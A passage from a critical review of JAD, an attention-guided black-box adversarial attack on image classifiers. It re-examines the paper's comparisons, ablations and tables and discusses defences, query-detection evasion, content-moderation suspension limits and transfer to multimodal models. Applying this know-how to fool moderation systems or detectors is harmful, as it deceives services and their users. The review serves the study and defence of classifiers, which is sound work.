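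CDMA's advantage over GFCS is much larger in targeted attacks. On Tiny-ImageNet, both succeeded on about 85% of images for ResNet-50, but GFCS took 251 queries on average and CDMA took 18. Sampling from a trained generator therefore saves many queries on difficult tasks, and CDMA did this without attention maps.

The comparison between CDMA and JAD on individual CIFAR-10 targets is mixed. Each cell in this table gives CDMA's figure first and JAD's second.

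| Target | Success rate | Mean queries over successes | Mean with failures counted as 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 99.68%, 99.79% | 4.08, 2.18 | 7.3, 4.3 |
| DenseNet-169 | 99.12%, 99.22% | 6.54, 5.32 | 15.3, 13.1 |
| Inception-v3 | 99.67%, 98.53% | 3.61, 6.01 | 6.9, 20.6 |
| Swin-T | 94.08%, 97.17% | 6.27, 8.21 | 65.1, 36.3 |
| ViT-S | 92.07%, 95.24% | 4.04, 9.14 | 83.0, 56.3 |
| DeiT-B | 90.59%, 93.57% | 20.20, 10.26 | 112.4, 73.9 |

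JAD needed more queries per success than CDMA on Inception-v3, Swin-T and ViT-S. On the two transformers, this is at least partly because JAD succeeded on images where CDMA failed, and difficult images take more queries. When failures are counted, JAD did better on both transformers. On Inception-v3, it did worse on every measure.

On CIFAR-100, JAD needed fewer queries per success than CDMA on all six targets, but counting each failure as 1,000 queries puts CDMA ahead on two of them. The means are then 24.2 for JAD and 17.3 for CDMA on ResNet-50, and 32.0 and 14.7 on DenseNet-169. JAD failed more often on both, fooling ResNet-50 on 97.79% of images and DenseNet-169 on 97.08%, compared with 98.90% and 99.13% for CDMA. JAD still has the lower mean on the other four targets.

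Li and colleagues report no comparison of JAD and CDMA on ImageNet. They trained CDMA there for 100 epochs but left out the results, which they judged unrepresentative. JAD had the advantage of a pre-trained generator. Its large lead on ImageNet is therefore over search attacks, and nobody has measured how much of that lead a well-trained generator would achieve without attention maps.

### Two teachers against one

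JAD learned from VGG-16 and ViT-Base, while MCG-Attack and CDMA used only VGG-16. If JAD does better on transformers, the joint attention map could be responsible. JAD's training data could also produce that result on its own because, unlike CDMA's, it included images made to fool a transformer.

CDMA is sensitive to its surrogates. Liu and colleagues originally used three CNN surrogates. The table compares their targeted success rates with those Li and colleagues obtained for CDMA and JAD.

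| Images and target | CDMA, three CNN surrogates | CDMA, VGG-16 only | JAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 94.65% | 83.56% | 83.71% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-169 | 95.52% | 87.43% | 89.52% |
| CIFAR-10, Inception-v3 | 91.67% | 80.21% | 83.55% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 82.79% | 32.24% | 79.65% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-169 | 77.25% | 67.75% | 72.98% |
| CIFAR-100, Inception-v3 | 83.42% | 66.83% | 71.86% |

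The original CDMA did better than JAD in all six cases and needed fewer queries in each. The comparison is rough because each group trained its own target models and the two probably used different test images. Two of the three surrogates are also smaller relatives of the targets ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169. But none is related to Inception-v3, where the original CDMA still led JAD by 8 points on CIFAR-10 and almost 12 on CIFAR-100. JAD's advantage over CDMA in targeted attacks on CNNs may therefore exist only because CDMA had a single surrogate.

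Extra CNNs would not necessarily give CDMA the same advantage on transformers. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, images made on four CNNs together fooled ViT only about a third of the time, and SVRE, which reduces the variation between the surrogates' gradients, did no better.

Adding a transformer to the surrogate ensemble can raise success rates even without attention maps. Chen and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers using a plain ensemble of three CNNs and a perturbation budget of 8/255. Their images fooled three transformers in 10.75% of cases on average. Adding the small transformer ViT-Tiny to the ensemble raised this rate to 22.45%, and the rate on CNNs from 50.92% to 57.32%. When ViT-Tiny replaced one of the CNNs instead, the rate on transformers was only 12.46%. The value of a transformer depends on the other surrogates, so these figures don't show how much ViT-Base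 contributes to JAD.

The way an attack combines its surrogates also matters. In another test with two CNNs and two transformers, Chen and colleagues fooled transformers in 23.94% of cases with a plain ensemble. The weighting from their AdaEA attack alone raised this to 40.18%, its filter for conflicting gradients alone raised it to 47.57%, and using both raised it to 49.69%. All four versions used the same surrogates, so this comparison isolates the effect of the method, unlike JAD's comparison with CDMA.

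Zou and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results suggest how effective mixed surrogates can be without queries. With two small transformers and two CNNs as surrogates, and half of JAD's perturbation budget, SMER fooled four transformers in 90.8% of cases without attention maps, and NAMEA reached 96.1%. Both used momentum and random resizing. JAD averaged 95.3% on its three transformers with up to 1,000 queries. These figures can't be used to rank the methods, because the targets differ and one of the surrogates is a small version of DeiT-B. But success above 90% on CIFAR-10 transformers does not require attention distillation.

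To separate the two explanations, one would train the same generator in four ways:

| Source of adversarial images | Without attention losses | With attention losses |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Closest to CDMA | Not reported |
| VGG-16 and ViT-Base | The missing control | JAD |

The difference between the two cells in the bottom row would be the effect of attention. On CIFAR-10, CDMA fooled transformers in 92.2% of cases, and JAD did so in 95.3%. If the missing control also reached 95.3%, the second teacher could explain the whole gain, but if it stayed at 92.2%, the second teacher's images would have added nothing without the maps. The control has to use JAD's generator and search because JAD also differs from CDMA in its pre-trained model, compressed encodings and use of several candidates per round.

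A further version could give each image the attention map of a different image. This would keep the extra losses, but the maps would no longer mark the relevant regions. If the success rate stayed the same, the losses might just be making training steadier.

### Checking the transfer table

Li and colleagues also compared JAD with five transfer-based attacks. They made images using each of six surrogates and tested them on VGG-19, Inception-v3, DenseNet-121, DeiT-B, Swin-T and ViT-S. When the surrogate was also one of the targets, they entered 100% and marked it as a white-box result.

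Their averages treat these entries inconsistently. With ViT-S as the surrogate, JAD fooled DeiT-B in 78.56% of cases and Swin-T in 88.96%. Its published average for transformers is 89.18%, which includes the 100% for ViT-S itself. The average for L2T, one of the rivals, is 88.97% and leaves that entry out. Calculated in the same way, JAD's average is

(78.56 + 88.96) / 2 = 83.76%.

JAD therefore falls from slightly ahead of L2T to 5 points behind. Over all targets, its average falls from 88.38% to 86.06%, below L2T's 87.75%. With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, the inconsistency is reversed, because L2T's average includes the white-box entry and JAD's does not.

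The next table gives the averages recalculated without the white-box entries. The best rival in each cell is usually L2T or MuMoDIG, which collects gradients along a path of altered images, but ATT (adaptive token tuning) is the best rival on transformers when the surrogate is ViT-B or ViT-S.

| Surrogate | JAD on CNNs | Best rival on CNNs | JAD on transformers | Best rival on transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
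| VGG-16 | 92.3% | 93.0% | 81.1% | 63.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 93.0% | 95.5% | 91.2% | 77.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 95.9% | 95.3% | 82.9% | 79.2% |
| ViT-B | 89.3% | 85.3% | 92.9% | 93.7% |
| ViT-S | 87.6% | 86.9% | 83.8% | 90.3% |
| DeiT-B | 91.9% | 91.1% | 92.9% | 92.7% |

JAD's biggest leads, 17 and 13 points, are on transformers when the surrogate is a CNN. Elsewhere it is usually within a few points of the best rival, but it is clearly behind on transformers when the surrogate is ViT-S.

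The second teacher would produce this pattern. Li and colleagues do not explain what changing the surrogate means for JAD. If the generator still learned from VGG-16 and ViT-Base, and the surrogate only helped to refine each image, then JAD had access to a transformer even in the rows for CNN surrogates, while its rivals did not. Its lead would be greatest in those rows and would shrink once the rivals had a transformer too. If Li and colleagues instead replaced one of the teachers for each row, the comparison could be fairer, but they describe no such retraining.

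The ResNet-50 row probably comes from a test on only 38 images. JAD's six published success rates in that row are 92.11%, 86.84%, 100%, 89.47%, 97.37% and 86.84%, which match 35, 33, 38, 34, 37 and 33 successes out of 38. The other rows do not have this pattern. With 38 images, a single image changes a rate by 2.6 points. For DeiT-B, 34 successes give a 95% interval from about 76% to 96%, and the lower end is only just above MuMoDIG's 73.39%. For ViT-S, the interval includes the rival's result.

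The results for SIA, a rival method that transforms different blocks of an image at random, also look suspicious. With VGG-16 and ResNet-50 as surrogates, its rates are identical to two decimal places on five of the six targets. Two different networks are unlikely to match that often, so one row is probably a copy of the other. This doesn't affect the best-rival figures above for those two surrogates, since MuMoDIG did better than SIA in both rows.

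### What the ablations measure

The closest test to the missing control varies the attention weight, λ_attn, which sets how strongly the generator must match the joint map. Li and colleagues trained the generator with weights of 0, 1, 5, 10 and 20 and attacked a VGG model and a ViT model. Attack success fell when the weight rose from 0 to 1, peaked at 5 for both models, and was lower at 10 and 20. They conclude that moderate guidance helps and that too much restricts the generator.

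Setting λ_attn to 5 gave better results than setting it to zero, which is some evidence that attention helps during training. But the test used VGG and ViT, the same architectures that supplied JAD's adversarial images and maps, so the gain on unfamiliar models such as DenseNet-169 or Swin-T could be larger, smaller or absent. Setting λ_attn to zero also removes only one of the losses that use the joint map, so the generator may still have received some attention guidance.

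The dip at 1 is hard to explain if attention helps smoothly up to a point, but it could be random variation between training runs. The agreement between the two targets is only weak evidence against this, because both results at a given weight presumably come from the same generator, and a lucky run would improve both. Li and colleagues do not report repeated runs. For comparison, Zou and colleagues averaged five trials of each attack and found deviations below 0.6%, but repeating an attack does not involve retraining a generator.

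A second ablation varied the mask ratio, the share of the image where the generator could place changes during training. These are the results on CIFAR-10:

| Mask ratio | Success rate | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 80.86% | 2.87 |
| 0.75 | 76.21% | 3.06 |
| 0.50 | 74.45% | 3.67 |
| 0.25 | 59.27% | 11.25 |
| 0.00 | 32.81% | 16.01 |
| Falling gradually from 1.00 to 0.00 | 88.30% | 2.08 |

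With a fixed ratio, every restriction made the attack weaker. Restricting it to half the image kept most of the success, which is consistent with the mask selecting the important regions. But the paper doesn't compare this with a randomly chosen half, so we can't tell how much the selection mattered.

The gradual schedule beat unrestricted training by 7.4 points, the paper's best evidence that limiting where the generator makes changes can be useful. But the schedule also starts with no restrictions and makes the task harder as training goes on, and moving from easy to hard tasks can help for reasons unrelated to attention. Running the same schedule with random regions would test whether the gain depends on attention.

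At zero, the attack still succeeded on almost a third of images, which is puzzling because the generator should have learned no useful perturbation if it could not place changes anywhere. Those successes could come from the search during the attack, distortion when the encoder compresses the image, or images that the target already misclassified. Any of these would also contribute to the success rates in the other rows. The setting differs in some way from that of the main tests, since even the best rate here is below 93.57%, JAD's lowest untargeted rate on CIFAR-10.

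The third ablation varies the number of candidate images per round and involves no attention maps. The success rate rose from 72.86% with one candidate to 92.86% with five. These rates match 51 and 65 successes out of 70, and the mean query counts also fit those numbers, so the test probably used 70 images. Fourteen more successes is still a large improvement for so small a sample.

JAD's search is most like CDMA's when it uses one candidate per round. In that setting its success rate was 72.86%, far below the 99.68% that CDMA achieved on ResNet-50 with CIFAR-10 in the main comparison. The 70 images were a selected subset and may have been unusually difficult, since JAD with five candidates succeeded on only 92.86% of them, compared with 99.79% in the main test. Even so, using five candidates instead of one added 20 points, while JAD's lead over CDMA in untargeted attacks was never more than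 about 3 points on any target. Attributing that lead to attention would require comparing the two methods with the same number of candidates.

### Attention guidance during the attack

Li and colleagues originally wanted to use attention maps during the attack as well as in training. They used maps from a transformer to guide attacks on a CNN, and maps from a CNN to guide attacks on a transformer. The guidance did not bring the improvement they expected, and in some configurations it lowered the success rate, so the final method does not use it.

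They attribute this to misalignment between the maps and the regions the target model relies on. If this is right, it counts against JAD's central hypothesis. If CNNs and transformers relied on largely the same regions, a map from either family should have been a reasonable guide to the other.

A simpler possibility is that any restriction under the maximum norm takes away options. The mask-ratio test supports this, since success fell as the permitted region shrank. Comparing the attention map with a random mask of the same size would separate the two explanations. If the random mask did as much harm, the restriction itself would be the problem. The paper does not include this comparison, nor does it describe an attack guided by the joint map, which might do better than a map from the wrong family.

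None of this rules out a benefit from attention in training. A generator learns from many examples which kinds of changes fool a classifier, and an attention map could help it learn faster or ignore accidental patterns in the background. The map would then help before the attack began, much as copying attention improved the students in Ponnock's experiments even though the maps themselves did not account for the students' robustness. The peak at a weight of 5 is consistent with this, but only on the two architectures that supplied the maps.

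A fixed map is less useful during an attack because the target's answers already show whether a change works. Li and colleagues suggest adapting the guided regions to each target in future work, and advise against using maps from an architecture that differs from the target's. In a true black-box attack, the attacker does not know the target's architecture and would have to use queries to find out.

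## How far the results extend to defended and unfamiliar systems

JAD's tests favoured the attacker. The generator, its two teachers and the targets all learned from the same public datasets, so the attacker already had images similar to the targets' training data and the same set of labels. The targets had no defences, except in one experiment on ResNet-50. The perturbation budget of 16/255 was also twice the limit that Yang and colleagues used on CIFAR-10.

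### What the attacker has at the start

Suya and colleagues classify attacks partly by how much the attacker's data overlaps with the target's training data and whether there is enough of it to train a useful model. JAD assumes plenty of data and complete overlap. An attacker facing a private service is more likely to have plenty of data that only loosely resembles the target's, such as ImageNet photographs when the target classifies medical scans. None of the 164 attacks that Suya and colleagues surveyed was designed for that situation.

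Comparing attacks under unequal assumptions can also reverse their ranking. ODS-RGF, a query attack, uses surrogates to choose which directions to test. In the paper that introduced it, ODS-RGF needed fewer queries than Square Attack, which uses no surrogate. The ranking reversed when Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same four surrogates. Their hybrid first tries an adversarial image built on the surrogates and runs Square Attack only if that image fails.

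| Attack | Success rate | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, no surrogates | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF, four surrogates | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Hybrid, four surrogates | 100% | 117 |

If each remaining image took the usual 2,317 queries, a mean of 117 implies that the first attempt fooled the target on about 95% of images and so accounted for most of the saving.

JAD's comparison with RayS has the same weakness, since RayS uses no surrogate and JAD has two teachers. On CIFAR-10, RayS needed a mean of about 308 queries. If an adversarial image built on VGG-16 and ViT-Base worked 80% of the time, trying it before RayS would cut that mean to about 62. At 95%, the mean would be about 16, compared with 6.9 for JAD. JAD might still need fewer queries, but the gap would be much smaller than the published figures suggest.

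An attack's success also depends on how much information the target model returns. Suya and colleagues report that in targeted attacks with 10,000 queries per image, the best label-only attack succeeds 20% of the time, while attacks that receive every class score almost always succeed. RayS uses only labels. Part of Li and colleagues' description implies that JAD ranks its candidates by their loss on the target. If so, JAD had more information than RayS on every query.

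Even a pure transfer attack's measured success depends on the limits the experimenter sets. MIDI-FGSM did slightly worse than SMI-FGSM when both ran for 100 steps, but better when both ran for the same length of time, because each of its steps takes about half as long. Suya and colleagues also found that halving the perturbation budget from 16/255 to 8/255 could reduce an attack's success rate from nearly 100% to below 60%. Li and colleagues report no results for JAD at a smaller budget.

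### Cleaning the image before classification

The only experiment on defended systems used defences that alter every image before it reaches the classifier. JPEG compression discards fine detail. Bit-depth reduction rounds colours to fewer levels, and pixel deflection replaces some pixels with their neighbours and then smooths the result. NRP is a network trained to remove adversarial changes. Diffusion purification adds random noise and then uses a diffusion model to remove it, ideally along with the adversarial pattern.

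Large changes can survive this kind of cleaning. Suppose bit-depth reduction leaves eight levels per colour, so that values from 96 to 127 become one level and values from 128 to 159 become the next. Changing a pixel from 120 to 125 then has no effect, but changing it to 136 moves it to the next level, and rounding increases the change from 16 to 32.

Li and colleagues made adversarial images on ResNet-50 with CIFAR-10, then cleaned them and measured how many still fooled the classifier:

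| Defence | RayS | ADBA | MCG-Attack | CDMA | JAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 41.12% | 23.69% | 32.70% | 61.36% | 65.40% |
| NRP | 31.33% | 63.27% | 83.62% | 80.17% | 83.71% |
| Diffusion purification | 71.85% | 85.68% | 59.38% | 68.75% | 88.28% |
| Bit-depth reduction | 23.17% | 21.38% | 32.70% | 82.50% | 78.10% |
| Pixel deflection | 40.42% | 34.83% | 20.53% | 84.02% | 84.88% |

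JAD has the highest rate in four rows, but its lead over the next attack is only 0.1 points for NRP and 0.9 for pixel deflection. RayS and ADBA generally do much worse, probably because they search for images that only just change the label, which a little cleaning can undo. CDMA, which has no attention maps, does about as well as JAD against three of the five defences, so much of this robustness may come from generating the whole image with a diffusion model.

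The purification test probably used 128 images. Three of its five rates match 76, 88 and 113 successes out of 128, which would otherwise be an unlikely coincidence. The 95% interval for JAD's 113 successes runs from about 82% to 93% and includes ADBA's result.

The paper's text and table also differ on two results. JAD's rate under bit-depth reduction is 78.10% in the table but 45.15% in the text, which would put it 37 points behind CDMA. JAD's lead under purification is 6.2 points in the text but 2.6 in the table. MCG-Attack's rates for JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction are identical to two decimal places, so one of them may be a copying error.

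CDMA's score under purification is 68.75% here but 44.20% in Liu and colleagues' own paper. Their version used three surrogates instead of one, which should have made it stronger, so the difference more likely comes from the purifier's settings or the test images. The difference of almost 25 points is larger than JAD's lead over CDMA in the table, so that lead may not hold with another purifier.

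It is also strange that purification was the least effective defence against three of the five attacks. One explanation is that the purifier damages CIFAR-10 images so badly that ResNet-50 misclassifies many of them even without an attack. MCG-Attack's 59.38% is a rough upper limit on that error rate. If the purifier caused all of those errors, JAD would have fooled the classifier on about 71% of the remaining images. Running clean images through each defence would settle this, but Li and colleagues do not report this test.

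The order of the experiment, however, tends to understate how well the attack would work against a defended system. JAD apparently finished each image on the undefended classifier before the image was cleaned. A real attacker would query the defended system and could keep trying after a failure.

Many websites compress the pictures that users upload, so JPEG compression can weaken an attack even where nobody intends it as a defence. If compression alone cuts JAD's success rate from almost 100% to 65%, its success rate on these sites could be well below its headline figures. Wang and colleagues warn that several studies test adversarial images with fractional pixel values, which an ordinary image file cannot store, and recommend saving each image as a file before testing it.

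### Adversarially trained targets

Adversarial training changes the classifier itself. At each training step, the developer attacks the current model and trains it to give the correct labels for the resulting images. Li and colleagues did not test JAD on such a model. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues did not include JAD, but it tested many other attacks on one, and also on a classifier protected by diffusion purification. These are untargeted success rates on ImageNet at 16/255:

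| Attack | Adversarially trained target | Diffusion purification |
|---|---|---|
| Plain iteration | 39.7% | 8.7% |
| Momentum | 40.6% | 13.3% |
| TIM | 41.7% | 32.3% |
| Seven generator attacks | 38.4% to 45.7% | 21.4% to 46.9% |
| OPS | 60.9% | 88.9% |
| DRA | 70.8% | 75.3% |

DRA fine-tunes the surrogate before attacking it, so that the surrogate's gradients follow the distribution of natural images more closely. DiffAttack is the generator attack most like JAD, because both work in the latent space of a diffusion model. It scored 45.7% and 34.3%.

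The figures in the middle column overstate the attacks' success because the benchmark's formula counts every wrong label, including those the adversarially trained model would give without an attack. Very different attacks all score about 40%, which suggests that the model makes many such errors. If its error rate on unaltered images were 38%, DiffAttack would be fooling it on about 12% of the images it would otherwise classify correctly, OPS on 37% and DRA on 53%. A lower error rate would make all three shares larger.

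An attack's success on undefended networks poorly predicts its success against defences. LTP, another generator, fooled the undefended Inception-v3 in 98.8% of cases but succeeded in only 26.0% against purification. TIM, which blurs the gradient, did little to improve transfer to transformers but more than doubled the momentum attack's success rate against purification. Smooth perturbations probably survive purification because they look less like the noise it removes.

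Targeted attacks almost always fail against these defences. M3D, the strongest of three targeted generators, reached the chosen label on 59.0% of images for Inception-v3, but on only 0.2% for the adversarially trained model and 1.7% under purification. OPS is listed at 45.2% and 39.1%, which is hard to believe because the same attack reached only 19.7% on the undefended VGG-16. Those two entries may count any wrong label as a success. JAD's targeted attacks on ImageNet transformers succeeded only about half the time without a defence, so there is little reason to expect them to do well against these defences.

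### Why a query count is not a cost

A content-moderation system may ignore thousands of harmless pictures but suspend an account after a few forbidden ones. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, therefore separate the queries that the target still recognises from those that get past it:

total cost = c·N_caught + N_passed,

where c is the cost of a caught query relative to one that passes.

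The social network X, for example, allows an account 2,400 posts a day but suspends it after an estimated five to ten violations. In ordinary label-only attacks, the target flags about half the queries, so with a limit of ten violations the attacker would lose the account after about 20 posts. Earlier "stealthy" attacks trigger fewer violations but can send a million harmless queries for every hundred flagged. The attacker would need ten accounts to stay within the violation limit, but about 400 to send that many queries in one day.

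Salmani and colleagues adapted four existing attacks to minimise the total cost, and tested them on 500 ImageNet images. When c was 1,000, their version of HSJA found perturbations about half as large as the original did at the same total cost. The gains were usually small when c was 2 or 5.

JAD looks good by this measure, at least when it succeeds. On ResNet-50 with CIFAR-10, its successful attacks took a mean of 2.18 queries, so an average of 1.18 were caught before one passed. If each caught query counts as 100 (c = 100) and each passing query as 1, JAD's total is 1.18 × 100 + 1 = 119. RayS took a mean of 309 queries, and if half were caught, its total would be about 15,600. If each JAD query is a round of five images, JAD's total rises to between 600 and 1,000, still far below that of RayS.

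Almost two thirds of the average cost comes from the 0.21% of these images on which JAD failed. Each failure used all 1,000 queries, and the target caught every query, for a cost of 100,000. Averaged over all images, failures add 210 to the cost and successes add 119. With a limit of ten violations per account, each failed image would use up 100 accounts. An attacker would do better to give up early, and a success rate measured with a limit of ten queries would be more informative here than one measured with 1,000.

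At the other extreme, an attacker can sometimes query a model without limit. Suya and colleagues give the example of a model that runs inside an encrypted enclave on the attacker's own computer, which hides the model's parameters but doesn't restrict queries. Saving queries has little value there, and the time needed to train JAD's generator could easily outweigh the benefit.

### Detecting repeated queries

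A service can also look for signs of an attack in the queries it receives. An attack like RayS sends hundreds of slightly different versions of one picture, which few ordinary users would do. Blacklight, a detector published in 2022, looks for these near-copies across all accounts.

Blacklight rounds the pixel values of each incoming image, cuts them into overlapping segments and computes a hash of each segment. A hash is a short code that is the same for identical inputs and almost certainly different for any others. Rounding removes most small differences, so two versions of one picture have many segments that match exactly. Blacklight keeps some of the hashes as a fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of earlier images. Suppose each fingerprint has 50 hashes and 25 matches trigger the alarm. Two steps of the same attack might share 40 hashes and trigger it, while two unrelated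 photographs might share none.

A detector that looks for near-copies of earlier queries can't catch an attack that succeeds on its first query, because it has nothing to compare that query with. If the attack takes two queries, the detector has one possible match and must act on it before returning the second answer. JAD's median is one query, so at least half of its successful attacks needed only one. Blocking every near-copy would therefore leave JAD with roughly half of its successes or more, but it would stop RayS, which averages about 300 queries, almost immediately.

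This argument depends on what Li and colleagues counted as a query. If JAD sends the target five candidates per round, even a "one-query" attack may submit five versions of the same picture, which the detector can compare. JAD's failed attacks are also easy to detect, since each one sends at least 1,000 related images.

Blacklight recognises near-copies by their pixels, so it becomes less reliable when successive queries differ more. Researchers have since defeated it with attacks that adapt to the detector. A more sensitive threshold would catch more attacks but would also flag innocent near-copies, such as reposted pictures and bursts of photographs from one camera. The service must also store fingerprints, and it can't match a new query to a fingerprint it has deleted. This kind of detection makes long searches harder, but robustness to a single well-made image has to come from the classifier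 or from cleaning the input.

### Targets unlike those in the tests

Li and colleagues did not test JAD on state-space models, medical classifiers, commercial services or multimodal models. The evidence on these targets comes from other attacks and varies a lot in quality.

A state-space vision model, such as Vision Mamba, cuts an image into patches like a transformer but has no attention weights. It processes the patches in order and updates a running summary, so JAD's joint map has no direct counterpart in it. Zhang and colleagues successfully transferred adversarial images from ViT-B/16 to MLP-Mixer and ResMLP, which also use patches without attention, so transfer to a state-space model is plausible. However, such a model combines its patches differently enough to need its own test.

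In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) ran seven attacks on four CNNs and three transformers, using medical images (tissue slides, skin photographs, retinal images and chest X-rays) and perturbation budgets from 2/255 to 32/255. Depending on the dataset, average transfer success was 52.8% to 95.4% between CNNs and 84.5% to 100% between transformers. They did not test transfer between CNNs and transformers, which JAD was designed for.

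Those rates are probably far too high. Curl and colleagues used networks pre-trained on ImageNet "without fine-tuning", so it is unclear how the networks could have learned the medical categories. They also counted every wrong answer after the attack as a success, so a classifier guessing at random among the nine tissue types would give a success rate of 89%. Increasing the perturbation budget 16-fold raised transfer success only from 75.5% to 79.0% for CNNs and from 91.4% to 92.8% for transformers, as we would expect if most of the errors were there before the attack.

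The ensemble attack reached 92.3%, compared with about 81% for the others, but it combined gradients from every model in a family, apparently including the target, so it was not a true transfer attack. A useful medical test would first train the classifiers on medical images, then attack only the images they classified correctly. It would also include surrogate models trained on other data, since hospitals rarely publish theirs.

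Cai and colleagues fooled Google Cloud Vision without attention maps, showing that a few queries can be enough against a deployed service. But a changed top label is a weak test because the service draws on tens of thousands of labels, as Suya and colleagues note. A picture of a poodle could move from "poodle" to "dog" and count as a success, although the answer is still correct.

Multimodal models, which take images and text together, differ more from JAD's targets. Some researchers use CLIP, an image-and-text model, as a classifier by having it pick the caption that best fits an image. Salmani and colleagues attacked CLIP in this setup, both with and without fine-tuning, and did better than the earlier stealthy attacks. A chat model answers in free text, so the attacker has no fixed label to check when deciding whether to stop. Someone has to judge whether the new description is wrong or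 only worded differently. Zhang, Bai and colleagues' results on LLaVA are a poor guide to closed models, because LLaVA's weights are public and its encoder is closely related to the surrogate they used.

Developers of the proprietary multimodal models of 2026 rarely disclose the image encoder or how they preprocess images, so an attacker knows much less about these models. JAD's teachers may also be poorly suited to attacking them. According to Wang and colleagues, attacks transfer between image-and-text models because training brings matching pictures and captions close together in a shared space, whereas VGG-16 and ViT-Base were trained only to assign labels. Zhang, Bai and colleagues found that even image-and-text encoders can differ in which patches matter, so a joint map from two classifiers could easily highlight the wrong parts of the picture. A teacher trained on both images and text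 would be a more natural choice.
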